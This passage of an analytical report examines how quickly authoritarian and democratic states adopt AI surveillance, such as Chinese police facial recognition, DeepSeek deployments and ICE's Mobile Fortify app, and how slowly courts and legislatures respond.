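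His own examples suggest that the system works quickly once the authorities know what to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion on Chinese platforms rose briefly before censors suppressed it, and one user reported that a private joke about "immortality" never reached his colleague. A blank sheet of paper is harder to censor because it has no words for a filter to read. Human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases.

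People also keep changing their slang, so the software needs frequent retraining. The state's supervision of large platforms helps Beijing control the companies, but it may hinder this retraining. Since March 2022 China's internet regulator has required large platforms to register details of their recommendation algorithms, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that major updates can trigger a security review.

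It is unclear how much any of this weakens a government. A reader who commented on Farrell's article pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949, mostly without good data on public opinion, and that reports from local officials and informants have served it well enough. Farrell worries that a ruler who silences complaints may not learn how angry people are until a small protest spreads. Even a government that has managed with bad data for decades can badly misjudge a sudden crisis. Authoritarian governments run confidential opinion polls and petition systems to reduce this risk.

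The problem also affects some databases much more than others. Fear changes what people write, but not their faces or dates of birth. Frightened citizens can wear masks or leave their phones at home, but they still need identity cards. An autocracy may therefore have excellent data for finding people but poor data on what they think.

### Armies that rulers keep divided

A ruler may have more to fear from the army than from the opposition, and the usual precautions against a coup make an army worse at fighting. *The Dictator's Army* (2015), by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, describes how rulers who fear a coup promote officers for loyalty rather than skill, restrict realistic training, concentrate decisions at the top and discourage commanders from sharing information with one another. These practices, a form of *coup-proofing*, work by making it harder for officers to coordinate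 in secret, but they also make it harder for them to coordinate in battle. Saddam Hussein's army performed poorly for much of its war with Iran in the 1980s, but fought better late in the war, after he had loosened some of the restrictions.

In Horowitz's terms, coup-proofing leaves a state with plenty of money but little organizational capacity. It also damages the communication channels that Henderson and Clark think an organization needs to learn a new arrangement. Unlike Kasper's engineers, who talked to one another about the wrong things, officers in a coup-proofed army may be afraid to talk at all.

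Many military uses of AI depend on pooled information, such as a live picture of where every unit is. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to create one, because it would be just as useful to plotters. Similarly, a ruler who has set several security agencies to watch one another may prefer that each keep its own files rather than share a single police database, in which case the software can search only a fraction of the state's records.

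Feldstein's point about loyalty is a reason to expect the opposite. If AI can watch officers for signs of disloyalty, or do work that would otherwise need many soldiers, a ruler could depend less on people who might refuse an order. So the rulers least able to reorganize their armies around AI may want it most. They would probably begin with a favored unit, such as a presidential guard, and leave the regular army as it is.

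Such rulers may find repression easier than war. Talmadge's theory concerns conventional battle, in which large forces have to respond quickly to an enemy trying to surprise them. Arresting a hundred people from a list is a simpler task, and one loyal agency can do it alone. A government that is slow to adopt AI for fighting a foreign army could therefore still adopt it quickly for suppressing a newspaper.

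### When the machinery helps

An incumbent's head start should be longest when AI improves a task that one agency already performs, using records that are hard to falsify, against targets the agency can already name. Searching for a known strike organizer meets all three conditions. The agency needs no new structure, and the same officers can keep making the arrests.

Existing state machinery becomes a hindrance when a tool needs information that agencies have kept from one another, when alerts arrive faster than officers can check them, or when the software needs the opinions of people who are afraid to express them. Predicting an uprising has most of these problems. More money helps with some of them because a government can hire more analysts, but people it has taught to keep quiet still won't answer frankly.

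A government slowed by organizational faults may still be ahead, because its advantage depends on its lag relative to the challenger's. A ministry that takes five years to make a camera network useful is still ahead of an opposition that will never have one. The government's faults matter most in contests where the challenger needs few of the state's assets. Such contests include some kinds of fighting and perhaps cyberattacks, but not mass arrests.

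The head start can also shrink with use. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the state to have an advantage at first, because advanced surveillance takes money and central coordination. They expect it to lose some of that advantage as people learn how the system works and where it fails. They argue that much of the system's power comes from the belief that it sees everything, which makes people censor themselves even when nobody is watching. The government can sustain that belief with very little effort until the cameras visibly fail to stop something.

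Cost is another reason the advantage may not last. Feldstein counts savings among the benefits of AI surveillance, but Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's overall spending on "stability maintenance," the official term for domestic security. A Taiwanese defense institute put that spending at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. If AI only adds to this spending, a government with falling revenue may have to cut either the software or the staff who act on its alerts.

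## What happened when Chinese police bought facial recognition?

Much of China's spending on domestic security goes through government contracts, which economists have used to measure how quickly police buy AI and what they gain from it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after an outbreak of unrest, and that bad conditions led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of it. The first finding looks solid, while the second is plausible but much less certain. Neither shows that the police adapted faster than the protesters did.

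### Three months to a contract

Beraja and colleagues took their data on unrest from the GDELT Project, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports around the world. They found 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

To measure purchases, the researchers matched nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 with a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other public security bodies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

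The comparison is between prefectures, a level of government below the province. Beraja and colleagues allowed for each prefecture's usual level of purchases and for anything that affected the whole country in a given quarter. In simplified form, their model is

contracts next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture's usual level + national level that quarter.

They estimated β at about 0.20, with both contracts and unrest measured in standard deviations. Based on a rough conversion using their averages, about 18 extra events in a prefecture came before about 0.7 extra contracts. The average prefecture had only 2.4 events and signed 1.7 contracts a quarter, so this was a modest response to a serious wave of unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras in the same quarter.

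The timing suggests that the police were reacting to unrest rather than preparing for it. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, peaked one quarter after it and then fell back.

This measured gap of about three months is only part of the deployment lag. It runs from an outbreak of unrest, when police could already buy the software, to the signing of a contract, before anyone has installed or connected anything. Because the data are quarterly, the gap in a particular case could be anything from a day to almost six months.

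The figure does show how fast local police can buy something once they want it. They also had cameras to connect facial recognition to. Skynet, a national program of cameras in public places, began in 2011, according to *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

If the protesters are the actor in the timing model, the time police take to buy the technology is part of R, the time until a countermeasure is in force. Three months plus installation is fast compared with a movement that takes years to grow, but during a two-week wave of protests the police have only what they installed earlier.

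### Why the weather matters

A city might have both protests and new police software for the same reason, such as rapid growth. To rule this out, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects unrest but gives the police no other reason to buy facial recognition.

They started with 18 daily weather measures, including rain, wind and visibility, and used a statistical method called LASSO to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. One of the strongest predictors was thunder in a prefecture on a day of unrest elsewhere in China. On such a day people in many cities may be ready to protest, but whether it thunders over a particular city is luck. If unrest caused by chance weather also leads to purchases, a hidden local cause is less likely to explain them.

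It did lead to purchases, and the estimate of β rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. That range is probably too high. The method splits the data at random, and when Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the original 0.20.

The method also depends heavily on combining weather with unrest elsewhere, because weather alone does not predict local unrest well. Storms could also affect purchases by damaging the local economy and so reducing the police budget, but allowing for local income and government revenue made almost no difference to the results.

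### Did the purchases reduce unrest?

Comparing cities that have a lot of police AI with cities that have little would not answer this, because police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather of the kind that usually comes with unrest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more AI. Their baseline result, again in standard deviations, is

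effect of such weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × S,

where S is how far the prefecture's stock of past police AI contracts is above the average. For an average prefecture the effect is 0.92. One standard deviation more AI reduces it to 0.69, or by a quarter.

Unrest fell by half or more where police had bought both AI and cameras, but cameras alone did not measurably reduce it. This is evidence that the software itself had an effect, since a rich or nervous police force would presumably buy plenty of cameras too.

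The estimate of 0.23 is imprecise, however. Its standard error is 0.12, so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The result is a little stronger with controls for differences in population.

Beraja and colleagues also tested other explanations for their result. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local government. Past unrest by itself also didn't weaken the effect of the weather.

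A year after buying facial recognition, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. The study doesn't date when police began using the software, and these hiring changes are its closest evidence. They suggest that within about a year the software had begun to change how the police worked, or at least how their managers expected them to work.

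### The people behind the cameras

The political scientist Minxin Pei, in *The Sentinel State* (2024), argues that Chinese surveillance depends above all on labor.

Pei told China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, that ordinary informants probably make up 0.7–1.1% of the population, or about 10 to 15 million people. He pieced together this rough estimate from yearbooks in which local governments report their achievements. Most of these informants are unpaid, and the police recruit more specialized informants separately.

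Pei told Rachel Cheung, for *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024), that only about 3% of what ordinary informants report concerns people whom the party regards as enemies. The rest informs officials about what is going on in society, including where trouble may be starting.

The party also organizes neighborhoods into grids of about 1,000 people, or 300 households. An attendant patrols each grid and uses a smartphone app to report problems with traffic, sanitation, safety or "social stability". Beijing first tried this about twenty years before Pei's book, and the government began extending it nationwide about ten years later. Pei thinks the system works less smoothly than its design suggests, because someone has to pay the attendants and make sense of all their reports.

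Universities, state-owned companies and neighborhood committees also watch people, which The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) calls "distributed surveillance". A party committee for political and legal affairs coordinates this work at each level of government. This arrangement lets China manage with about two million uniformed police. Pei calculates that China would need 8.5 million secret police to have as many per person as East Germany did.

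These people compile the watchlist. Pei estimates that two mass surveillance programs list between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Their network is a complementary asset that no software company could have sold to the police.

But the same network is poor at spotting threats from people who are not on the list. It can also be slow. Pei says the protests against covid controls in November 2022 surprised Beijing partly because they broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions, a delay that facial recognition does not shorten. Pei thinks a government has about 24 hours before other cities copy a protest.

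The police were better at finding protesters afterwards. According to Ryan and colleagues, the authorities traced and visited even those who had covered their faces and had never dealt with the police before. They may have tracked the protesters' phones.

### Other explanations for the drop in unrest

GDELT counts events that news organizations report, so it may have missed some unrest. If officials bought AI and tightened control of local news at the same time, unrest would appear to fall. Beraja and colleagues reply that China's censors have generally not targeted local unrest. They got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, and similar event counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. Censorship is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though all of these sources would miss protests that no journalist heard about.

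Some unrest may also have moved to other places. Organizers who know that one city has good cameras can meet in the next city, or online. Beraja and colleagues check for spillovers from one company to another, but they report no such check for unrest. If ten protests move from one city to another, the gap between the two cities changes by twenty while the national total stays the same, so movement would make the software look more effective than it was. The central government would gain nothing from such movement, even if local police were pleased with the result.

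The government was also expanding another form of policing, the neighborhood grids, across the country while police were buying facial recognition. The model removes changes that affected every prefecture equally, but a prefecture that bought software early may also have organized its grids early. Beraja and colleagues controlled for police hiring and got nearly the same result, but hiring records would not include unpaid informants.

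Their check on past unrest partly answers this objection. If police generally cracked down after every protest, by whatever means, the weather should have had less effect on later protests even where police had bought no software. Beraja and colleagues found no sign of that. The check would not detect a slower build-up of informants that happened to coincide with the purchases.

Pei's broader complaint is that nearly all research on Chinese surveillance relies on procurement records. These show what equipment the authorities acquired, but how they use it is highly classified. The cameras need constant cleaning because the country is dusty, and local governments, which pay about 85% of the domestic security budget, are short of money. Beraja and colleagues go beyond counting purchases by looking for effects on unrest and hiring. But they measure the stock of AI by adding up past contracts,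 so it may include systems that had stopped working. That sort of error would usually make a real effect look smaller.

The study's biggest gap for comparing deployment lags is that it has no data on when protesters started wearing masks, leaving their phones at home or organizing in new ways. It can therefore show that police bought quickly and probably benefited, but not who adapted first. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

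### Each purchase helped the supplier

The contracts also led the companies that won them to release more software. Beraja and colleagues looked at companies whose first public security contract came from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter, which they treat as a sign that the contract was politically motivated. Over the next two years, these companies released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers.

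Any large government contract might help a young company, so Beraja and colleagues also compared the police suppliers with companies whose first contract came from a different public body in a place with as much unrest. The police suppliers still released almost ten more products. After adjusting for company size and contract value, the difference was about four and could be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues argue that this adjustment goes too far, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps. When they used the weather to identify places with unrest, the adjusted difference was also about four, but it was less likely to be due to chance.

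The count includes new products and major upgrades but does not measure their quality. Still, police who order a second system can choose from more products, made by companies that may have learned from police data. Challengers gain little from this, because software for managing a shop does not help them organize a strike.

Governments in other countries can also benefit. Companies with a politically motivated police contract were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies with other contracts from similar places. Pei thinks foreign autocrats who buy Chinese equipment will improve their surveillance but won't match China's, because "they cannot import the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party).

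### Language models since 2025

The study's contract data end in 2019 and its unrest data in 2020, before large language models were widely available. Chinese police have since begun to adopt these models too, and this time the first step toward adoption took weeks.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen with four million residents, began using it on February 8, according to the South China Morning Post. Shenzhen put the full model on its government cloud on February 10, Shenzhen Government Online reported. Hangzhou announced the same month that it had added R1 to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. Many local police forces made similar announcements during the year.

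Anyone could download R1, but an opposition group would not have had Longgang's government data. The official in charge said his team had "boldly" fed that data into the model.

The local governments also deployed AI before they had detailed national instructions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) came out on October 10, eight months after Shenzhen's deployment, and do not recommend particular models.

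Longgang's officials claimed better governance in the same month they adopted R1, which left little time to measure any improvement. Ryan and colleagues warn that both officials and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate, and that some of the capabilities they describe may be marketing or propaganda. The table sorts some of Ryan and colleagues' examples by the evidence for them.

| System | Claimed use | Evidence that it works |
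|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek platform of the police in Weiyuan County, Gansu (2025) | Analyzing suspects' movements and vehicles | A social media post by the police |
| AI platform for Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai (2023) | Raising an alarm when crowds gather | A procurement document, which does not specify what kind of crowd |
| Hangzhou police City Brain (2020) | Matching faces in the street with wanted people | One arrest, made within 17 minutes, reported in the police ministry's newspaper |
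| Shanghai's 206 System (2019) | Advising on arrests, bail and detention | Two academics with inside access, who described over 50 variables behind such decisions |

Only the Weiyuan system is described as using a language model, and the evidence for it is some of the weakest. The best evidence is for the 206 System, which combines data from police, prosecutors and courts. A party commission assigned the project to Shanghai in 2017, and the system began operating in 2019. Combining several agencies' records probably takes closer to two years than three weeks, even for a government that badly wants it done.

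Ryan and colleagues conclude that China's city brains are still at a relatively early stage of using generative AI. The Strategist's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article from the same institute, makes the bolder claim that their report shows how quickly governments can integrate powerful models into surveillance. The evidence supports the claim that governments can install a model quickly, but not yet that they can quickly get results from it.

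Other accounts are also cautious. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* described police in late 2025 as exploring DeepSeek for surveillance, data analysis and report writing. *How Does DeepSeek Empower the Modernization of Public Security Work* (Lin, 2025), written from China's police university, still lists delayed responses and poor efficiency among the problems of digital policing.

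The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a more ambitious use in Yunnan province, where police have built a risk-prediction model with DeepSeek and move patrols in response to its warnings. One of its forecasts is that thefts will rise during major holidays, which an experienced officer could probably have predicted without the model.

The lag may be longest for some of the people the state watches most closely. DeepSeek and most other commercial models cannot yet monitor Uyghur or Tibetan well enough for the authorities, because companies have little reason to pay for training in languages with such small markets. The government is funding its own models for these languages and has begun testing some. In Xinjiang, police had orders to follow the older risk-scoring software without question, even though early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk.

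Language models could eventually help most with the paperwork that Pei describes. Millions of informants and grid attendants send in more reports than officials can easily combine, and a model can summarize text cheaply. Pei thinks the present system could be overwhelmed if the share of the population that needs watching rose from 1% to 2%. A model might help the police keep up with the extra files, but it would help much less with watching people, since local authorities sometimes assign five people to a single target around politically sensitive dates.

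## Do courts and legislatures move as fast as the agencies they check?

Chinese police can connect their records to a new AI model with little fear that a judge or legislator will make them disconnect it. American agencies have to reckon with both, but in one case the agency moved faster than either. Mobile Fortify, an app that lets an immigration officer point a phone at a stranger and see their name, personal details and any deportation order, went from an internal privacy document to officers' phones in under five months. By December 2026, almost a year and a half later, Congress had not restricted the app, and a federal judge had dismissed a lawsuit against it without deciding whether it was lawful. The quickest checks on the same agencies came from older laws, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

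### From the border to the sidewalk

Two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) use the app. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the country, while Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls the border. CBP announced facial recognition at ports of entry in September 2018, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a database of Trump administration immigration policies.

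DHS described the app in a privacy analysis dated February 2025, which the technology news site 404 Media later obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The officer photographs a person's face, and the app sends the image to the service that CBP uses to check travelers' faces. If nothing matches, the officer can capture the person's fingerprints with the phone's camera, and the app compares them with the largest biometric database in the US government. The person has no chance to refuse. DHS keeps the photographs and prints for 15 years, even if they match nothing, and officers may use the app on citizens as well as foreigners.

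CBP already had the photographs and the matching service, and ICE already had officers who stopped people, so most of the usual delays had passed before anyone built the app. The main remaining requirement was authority, much of which DHS could grant itself.

| Date | Agencies | Press, legislators and courts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | DHS describes the app in a privacy analysis | |
| June 2025 | ICE has told its deportation officers to use the app | 404 Media reveals this on June 26 from a leaked email |
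| September 2025 | ICE launches an app for local police on September 24 | Nine Democratic senators urge ICE on September 11 to stop using Mobile Fortify |
| October 2025 | CBP confirms that its agents use Mobile Fortify in the field | 404 Media reports that officers are scanning people they stop in public |
| November 2025 | CBP has launched its own app for local police | 404 Media reports this on November 4 |
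| January 2026 | Officers have used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times | Illinois and Chicago sue on January 12; Democrats in Congress introduce a bill on January 15 |
| June 2026 | ICE plans to offer face scanning to more than 1,000 local agencies | 404 Media reveals the plan on June 5 |
| November 2026 | | A judge dismisses the Illinois suit on November 30 |

Every response came after officers had the app, when a longer deployment lag does not help. The senators wrote 11 weeks after the leak, and the lawsuit and the bill took more than six months. If most of the 100,000 uses fell between the leak and the lawsuit, officers were using the app about 15,000 times a month, more than half the rate British police had reached after 13 years of face searches.

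The agencies had also moved on to new versions by then. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, describes the app for local police as a second app with much of Mobile Fortify's capability, but the Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites a report that the local police app is probably Mobile Fortify itself. A court order against one named app might not cover its successor.

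### How well does it work?

DHS maintains that Mobile Fortify does not violate constitutional rights, according to the Greek news site Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*. The department also says that the app has a deliberately high matching threshold and searches only limited CBP immigration data. Cox describes a much wider search of many databases at DHS and elsewhere in government.

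There is a reasonable case for giving officers a tool like this, because some people carry no documents or give a false name, and a correct match could send home a citizen who might otherwise spend hours in custody. A higher match threshold reduces false matches but also makes the system miss more correct ones, as British police found when they raised theirs.

The difficulty is that a street is a much harder place to match faces than an airport. Travelers stand still in good light, and the border service can usually compare them with a short list of people it expects. If *q* is the chance that two strangers' photographs match, and *N* is the number of photographs searched, the expected number of false matches is

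q × N.

Suppose *q*, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in a million. A search of 200 passengers on a flight then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a false match, while a search of 100 million photographs would produce about 100 of them. These numbers are invented. Engineers can raise the match threshold for a bigger database, but poor photographs are then more likely to match nobody.

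Dnews reports that street photographs are often poor because of bad light, fast-moving encounters and people who turn away from the camera. It also notes that researchers have found higher facial recognition error rates for women and people of color. Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that ICE uses the technology in exactly the conditions that produce the most false matches. 404 Media has reported that ICE's app misidentified one woman twice, and WIRED concluded that the app can't verify who someone is.

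Neither side has provided an error rate measured in street use. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether 100,000 uses led to a dozen wrong matches or several thousand. What officers do with a match also matters. British police are supposed to corroborate it before acting, whereas CBP's app for local police displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go.

### From migrants to the people watching them

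Two lawsuits allege that agencies have used the tool against people who watch or criticize them. That use matters for political control, while looking for people who have overstayed a visa is ordinary law enforcement.

In a class action in Maine, four residents say that ICE collected information on people who observed its arrests. One of them filmed an arrest in January 2026. According to the Israeli news site Ynet's *האח הגדול של טראמפ*, within days her address, phone number and details of her partner were in an investigative database that the software company Palantir had built for criminal cases. The partner says the ICE agent who entered the details phoned her and warned that the two women would go on terrorism watchlists if they observed arrests again. A CBP officer allegedly ran face searches on the agent's photographs.

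According to the Maine court records, the database automatically shares records with the system that CBP uses to screen people at the border (Kimery, 2026, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*). In the other suit, three observers say that DHS illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership in programs that speed trusted travelers through border checks (Raw Story, 2026, *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces*).

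DHS calls the Maine suit baseless and denies keeping a database of protesters. It says the agent created records only of people he considered a safety threat, that he put nobody on a terrorism watchlist, and that any misconduct by one agent does not reflect its policy. The courts have not yet established who is right. But if the Maine account is accurate, the agencies needed only days to use a system meant for criminals and travelers against a critic, because the records were already connected.

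### A lawsuit that came too late

The app was only one part of the Illinois suit, which also challenged Operation Midway Blitz, for which the federal government sent ICE and Border Patrol agents to Illinois in September 2025. The suit accused the agents of stopping people without reasonable grounds and tear-gassing bystanders. It also argued that Mobile Fortify goes far beyond the biometric collection that Congress has allowed, and cited examples of agents who appeared to scan citizens without their consent.

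Judge Sara Ellis did not reach those questions. Illinois and Chicago wanted an order about future conduct, so to have *standing*, the legal right to bring a case, they had to show that the harm was continuing or about to recur when they sued. By January the government had shifted its main effort to Minnesota, as World Journal's *伊州與芝城提告移民執法過當案 遭駁回* explains. Ellis found the threat of future misconduct too speculative, according to *Judge Axes Illinois' Challenge To Immigration Crackdown* (Bott, 2026).

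The judge took ten and a half months to rule that the state and city had sued too late. She wrote that she "does not condone" what the administration did, and gave them until February 1, 2027 to file a narrower complaint. It should cover policies that affect them directly and that the government is actively enforcing, according to a Chicago Sun-Times report quoted by Miller (2026) in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*.

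American courts have applied this test to policing for decades. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused to grant an order against chokeholds to a man whom police had choked, because he couldn't show that they were likely to do it to him again. The rule stops judges from supervising an agency based on a guess. It also leaves plaintiffs little time to sue, since their case may be speculative both before anyone is harmed and after the agents leave. An agency that moves from state to state every few months could stay ahead of such lawsuits, although there is no evidence that the government moved to Minnesota for that reason. Mobile Fortify does not leave a state in the same way, because it is on the phone of every officer who uses it, so a complaint from people whom officers are still scanning might do better.

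Illinois and Chicago moved faster in another lawsuit, which they filed in the fall of 2025 over the deployment of National Guard troops to the Chicago area. A federal judge blocked the deployment that October, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawsuit over Trump's deployment of National Guard to Chicago dismissed*. In December the Supreme Court refused to let it go ahead while the case continued, and the troops withdrew without having patrolled the city. The public knew the troops were coming, and existing law already limited when a president could send them. Lawyers have much less to work with when the public knows about an app only from a leaked email.

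Congress can ban a practice without waiting for a plaintiff, but it needs enough votes. The January bill would stop DHS from using Mobile Fortify or similar apps anywhere except at points of entry, where the technology originated. The bill has not become law. Its Democratic sponsors were in the minority in both houses, and even with a majority they would have needed the signature of the president, who directs the agencies, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

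### What agencies report about their own AI

Mobile Fortify may be an unusually fast case. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives a broader picture, based mainly on the inventories in which US agencies list their uses of AI. Agencies listed 710 uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Law enforcement accounted for 86 uses at DHS (36%) and 170 at the Justice Department (54%).

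Nearly 60% of the entries that gave a stage of deployment were for AI in the pilot stage or earlier. Brookings found causes such as a lack of AI specialists, cautious managers and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money is available. Agencies that want to survey the public about a new system may also wait six to nine months for approval. An app that sends photographs to an existing border service avoids many of these obstacles.

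The pilots give anyone who wants to act before a tool is in wide use a chance to do so. A congressional committee could read the list each year and ask about the police projects while they are still small. But it would need to know each project's safeguards, and the inventories are weak on these. Agencies must give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" uses, meaning those that serve as the principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. In 2025, the entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information.

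Some of the 85% may have had safeguards, since an agency may have tested a system without reporting it. Brookings also counts an entry as incomplete if the agency described a measure as "in process" for a system it was already using. Those entries are still troubling, because the agency started using the system before its safeguards were ready.

Agencies also have considerable freedom to decide which uses count as high-impact. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the Trump administration narrowed them to AI whose output is the principal basis for a decision. Between 2024 and 2025 agencies downgraded 32 uses, including nine for law enforcement at the Justice Department. Within DHS, ICE declared uses not high-impact when the output was not the principal basis for a decision, while CBP still labeled similar uses high-impact.

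The agencies reported all of these figures themselves. Some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting instructions. A few agencies listed ordinary statistical software, sometimes more than once, which inflates the count. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, and no agency has to list national security uses, so the inventories leave out many of the systems that would matter most in an executive takeover.

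### Seven years for phone records

Some of the delay in checking Mobile Fortify comes from Washington politics since 2025, but two older cases suggest the problem is more general.

In 2011 the FBI investigated a series of armed robberies around Detroit. It obtained phone company records showing 12,898 locations for one suspect, Timothy Carpenter, over 127 days. Agents had a court order, which required less evidence than a search warrant. Carpenter argued that obtaining the records without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In June 2018 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Carpenter v. United States*, holding that police generally need a warrant for such records.

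The decision came about seven years after the search, and Carpenter's conviction still stood. An appeals court upheld it in 2019 because the FBI had relied in good faith on the law at the time. Other courts had acted sooner; Massachusetts's highest court, for example, started requiring warrants in 2014. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that ICE and CBP were getting similar information by buying phone location data from a commercial supplier, a practice that *Carpenter* had not addressed.

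Carpenter left many other kinds of tracking unresolved. In September 2026, appeals judges seemed skeptical of a suit by two Illinois residents who say that state police search people unconstitutionally by storing license plate camera data for months, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit*. The Fourth Amendment had existed since 1791 when Carpenter arose, but its rule was so general that judges needed years to decide how it applied to a phone.

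The European Union tried to write specific rules instead. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared before legislators had agreed on a text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans took effect in February 2025. The bans cover indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and most police use of live facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

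The duties for high-risk systems, such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight, are taking much longer. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as policing and migration control, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The duties for policing systems will therefore start more than six and a half years after the proposal. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were not ready. A ban doesn't need such standards, which helps explain why it could start sooner.

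A long wait for a law to apply can also give agencies a reason to buy early. As passed, the AI Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply. A police force that installs a system before the rules apply may get more time to comply than one that installs it later.

### Laws that were there first

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, after a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint went bankrupt and left customers wondering who would get their data. The law requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or scans of facial geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, and Illinois's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they need not prove any further harm. The law largely avoids the problem that defeated the Midway Blitz suit,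 because people can claim damages for a past scan without having to predict that they will be scanned again.

Clearview AI started about nine years later. It copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a search engine for faces. The ACLU sued under the Illinois law in May 2020, a few months after the New York Times made the company widely known, and settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide, and to stop serving state and local police in Illinois for five years. The ACLU won these restrictions on a national facial recognition company using an existing state law about fingerprints, so no new legislation was needed.

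The settlement cut off shops and banks from Clearview's facial recognition but left the company free to sell it to federal agencies, which have the most coercive power. ICE signed a contract for it in September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The Illinois law covers private entities, and under the US Constitution a state generally can't regulate how federal agencies do their work.

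Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is still effective against companies. In August 2026 a judge allowed more than 22,000 truck drivers to sue the railroad Union Pacific together over finger scans, and rejected its defenses based on federal law and government contracting (Bott, 2026, *Union Pacific Loses Bid To Block BIPA Class Claims*). A similar case against a company that supplies federal officers would be much harder to win, because the government could argue that Illinois was really regulating its officers.

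San Francisco banned police and other city departments from using facial recognition in May 2019, and Oakland, Boston and several other cities followed. The timing was good, because few of these police forces had come to depend on the technology. But the bans don't cover federal agents, who can still scan faces in San Francisco. Local officers have also found ways around the bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. Cities can also reverse their bans. New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it again in 2022 during a rise in violent crime.

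A local ban on facial recognition might still stop city police from using the new immigration apps. But ICE is offering face scanning to police forces that have agreed to help with immigration enforcement, and cities with such bans are probably among the least likely to agree.

### Rules about arrests and speech

Judges have enforced existing federal law against ICE fairly quickly, without ruling on AI. One statute lets immigration officers arrest someone without a warrant only if the person is likely to escape before they can get one. On February 27, 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found that ICE had probably broken this rule during operations in Oregon in late 2025. He issued a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues.

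According to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*, officers had been using an app called Elite, which maps people with an "immigration nexus". That could mean a single past contact with the immigration authorities, even for someone who had since become a citizen. An officer testified that its leads were generally "not accurate". Kasubhai's order is harder to avoid than a law naming Elite would have been, because it restricts arrests and so still applies if ICE switches apps.

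A free speech lawsuit also won relief within months. In October 2025 Apple removed Eyes Up ICE, an app for documenting the agency's operations, and days later Facebook took down a Chicago group with a similar purpose. The creators sued in February 2026 and won a preliminary injunction in April. The judge found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding that the companies remove the material, according to Indiana Public Media's *Federal judge grants injunction for ICE tracker sites* (2026). But by then the creators had gone six months without the court's protection. Observers had needed the tools during that autumn's raids, and officials had taken them away by doing little more than pressuring two companies.

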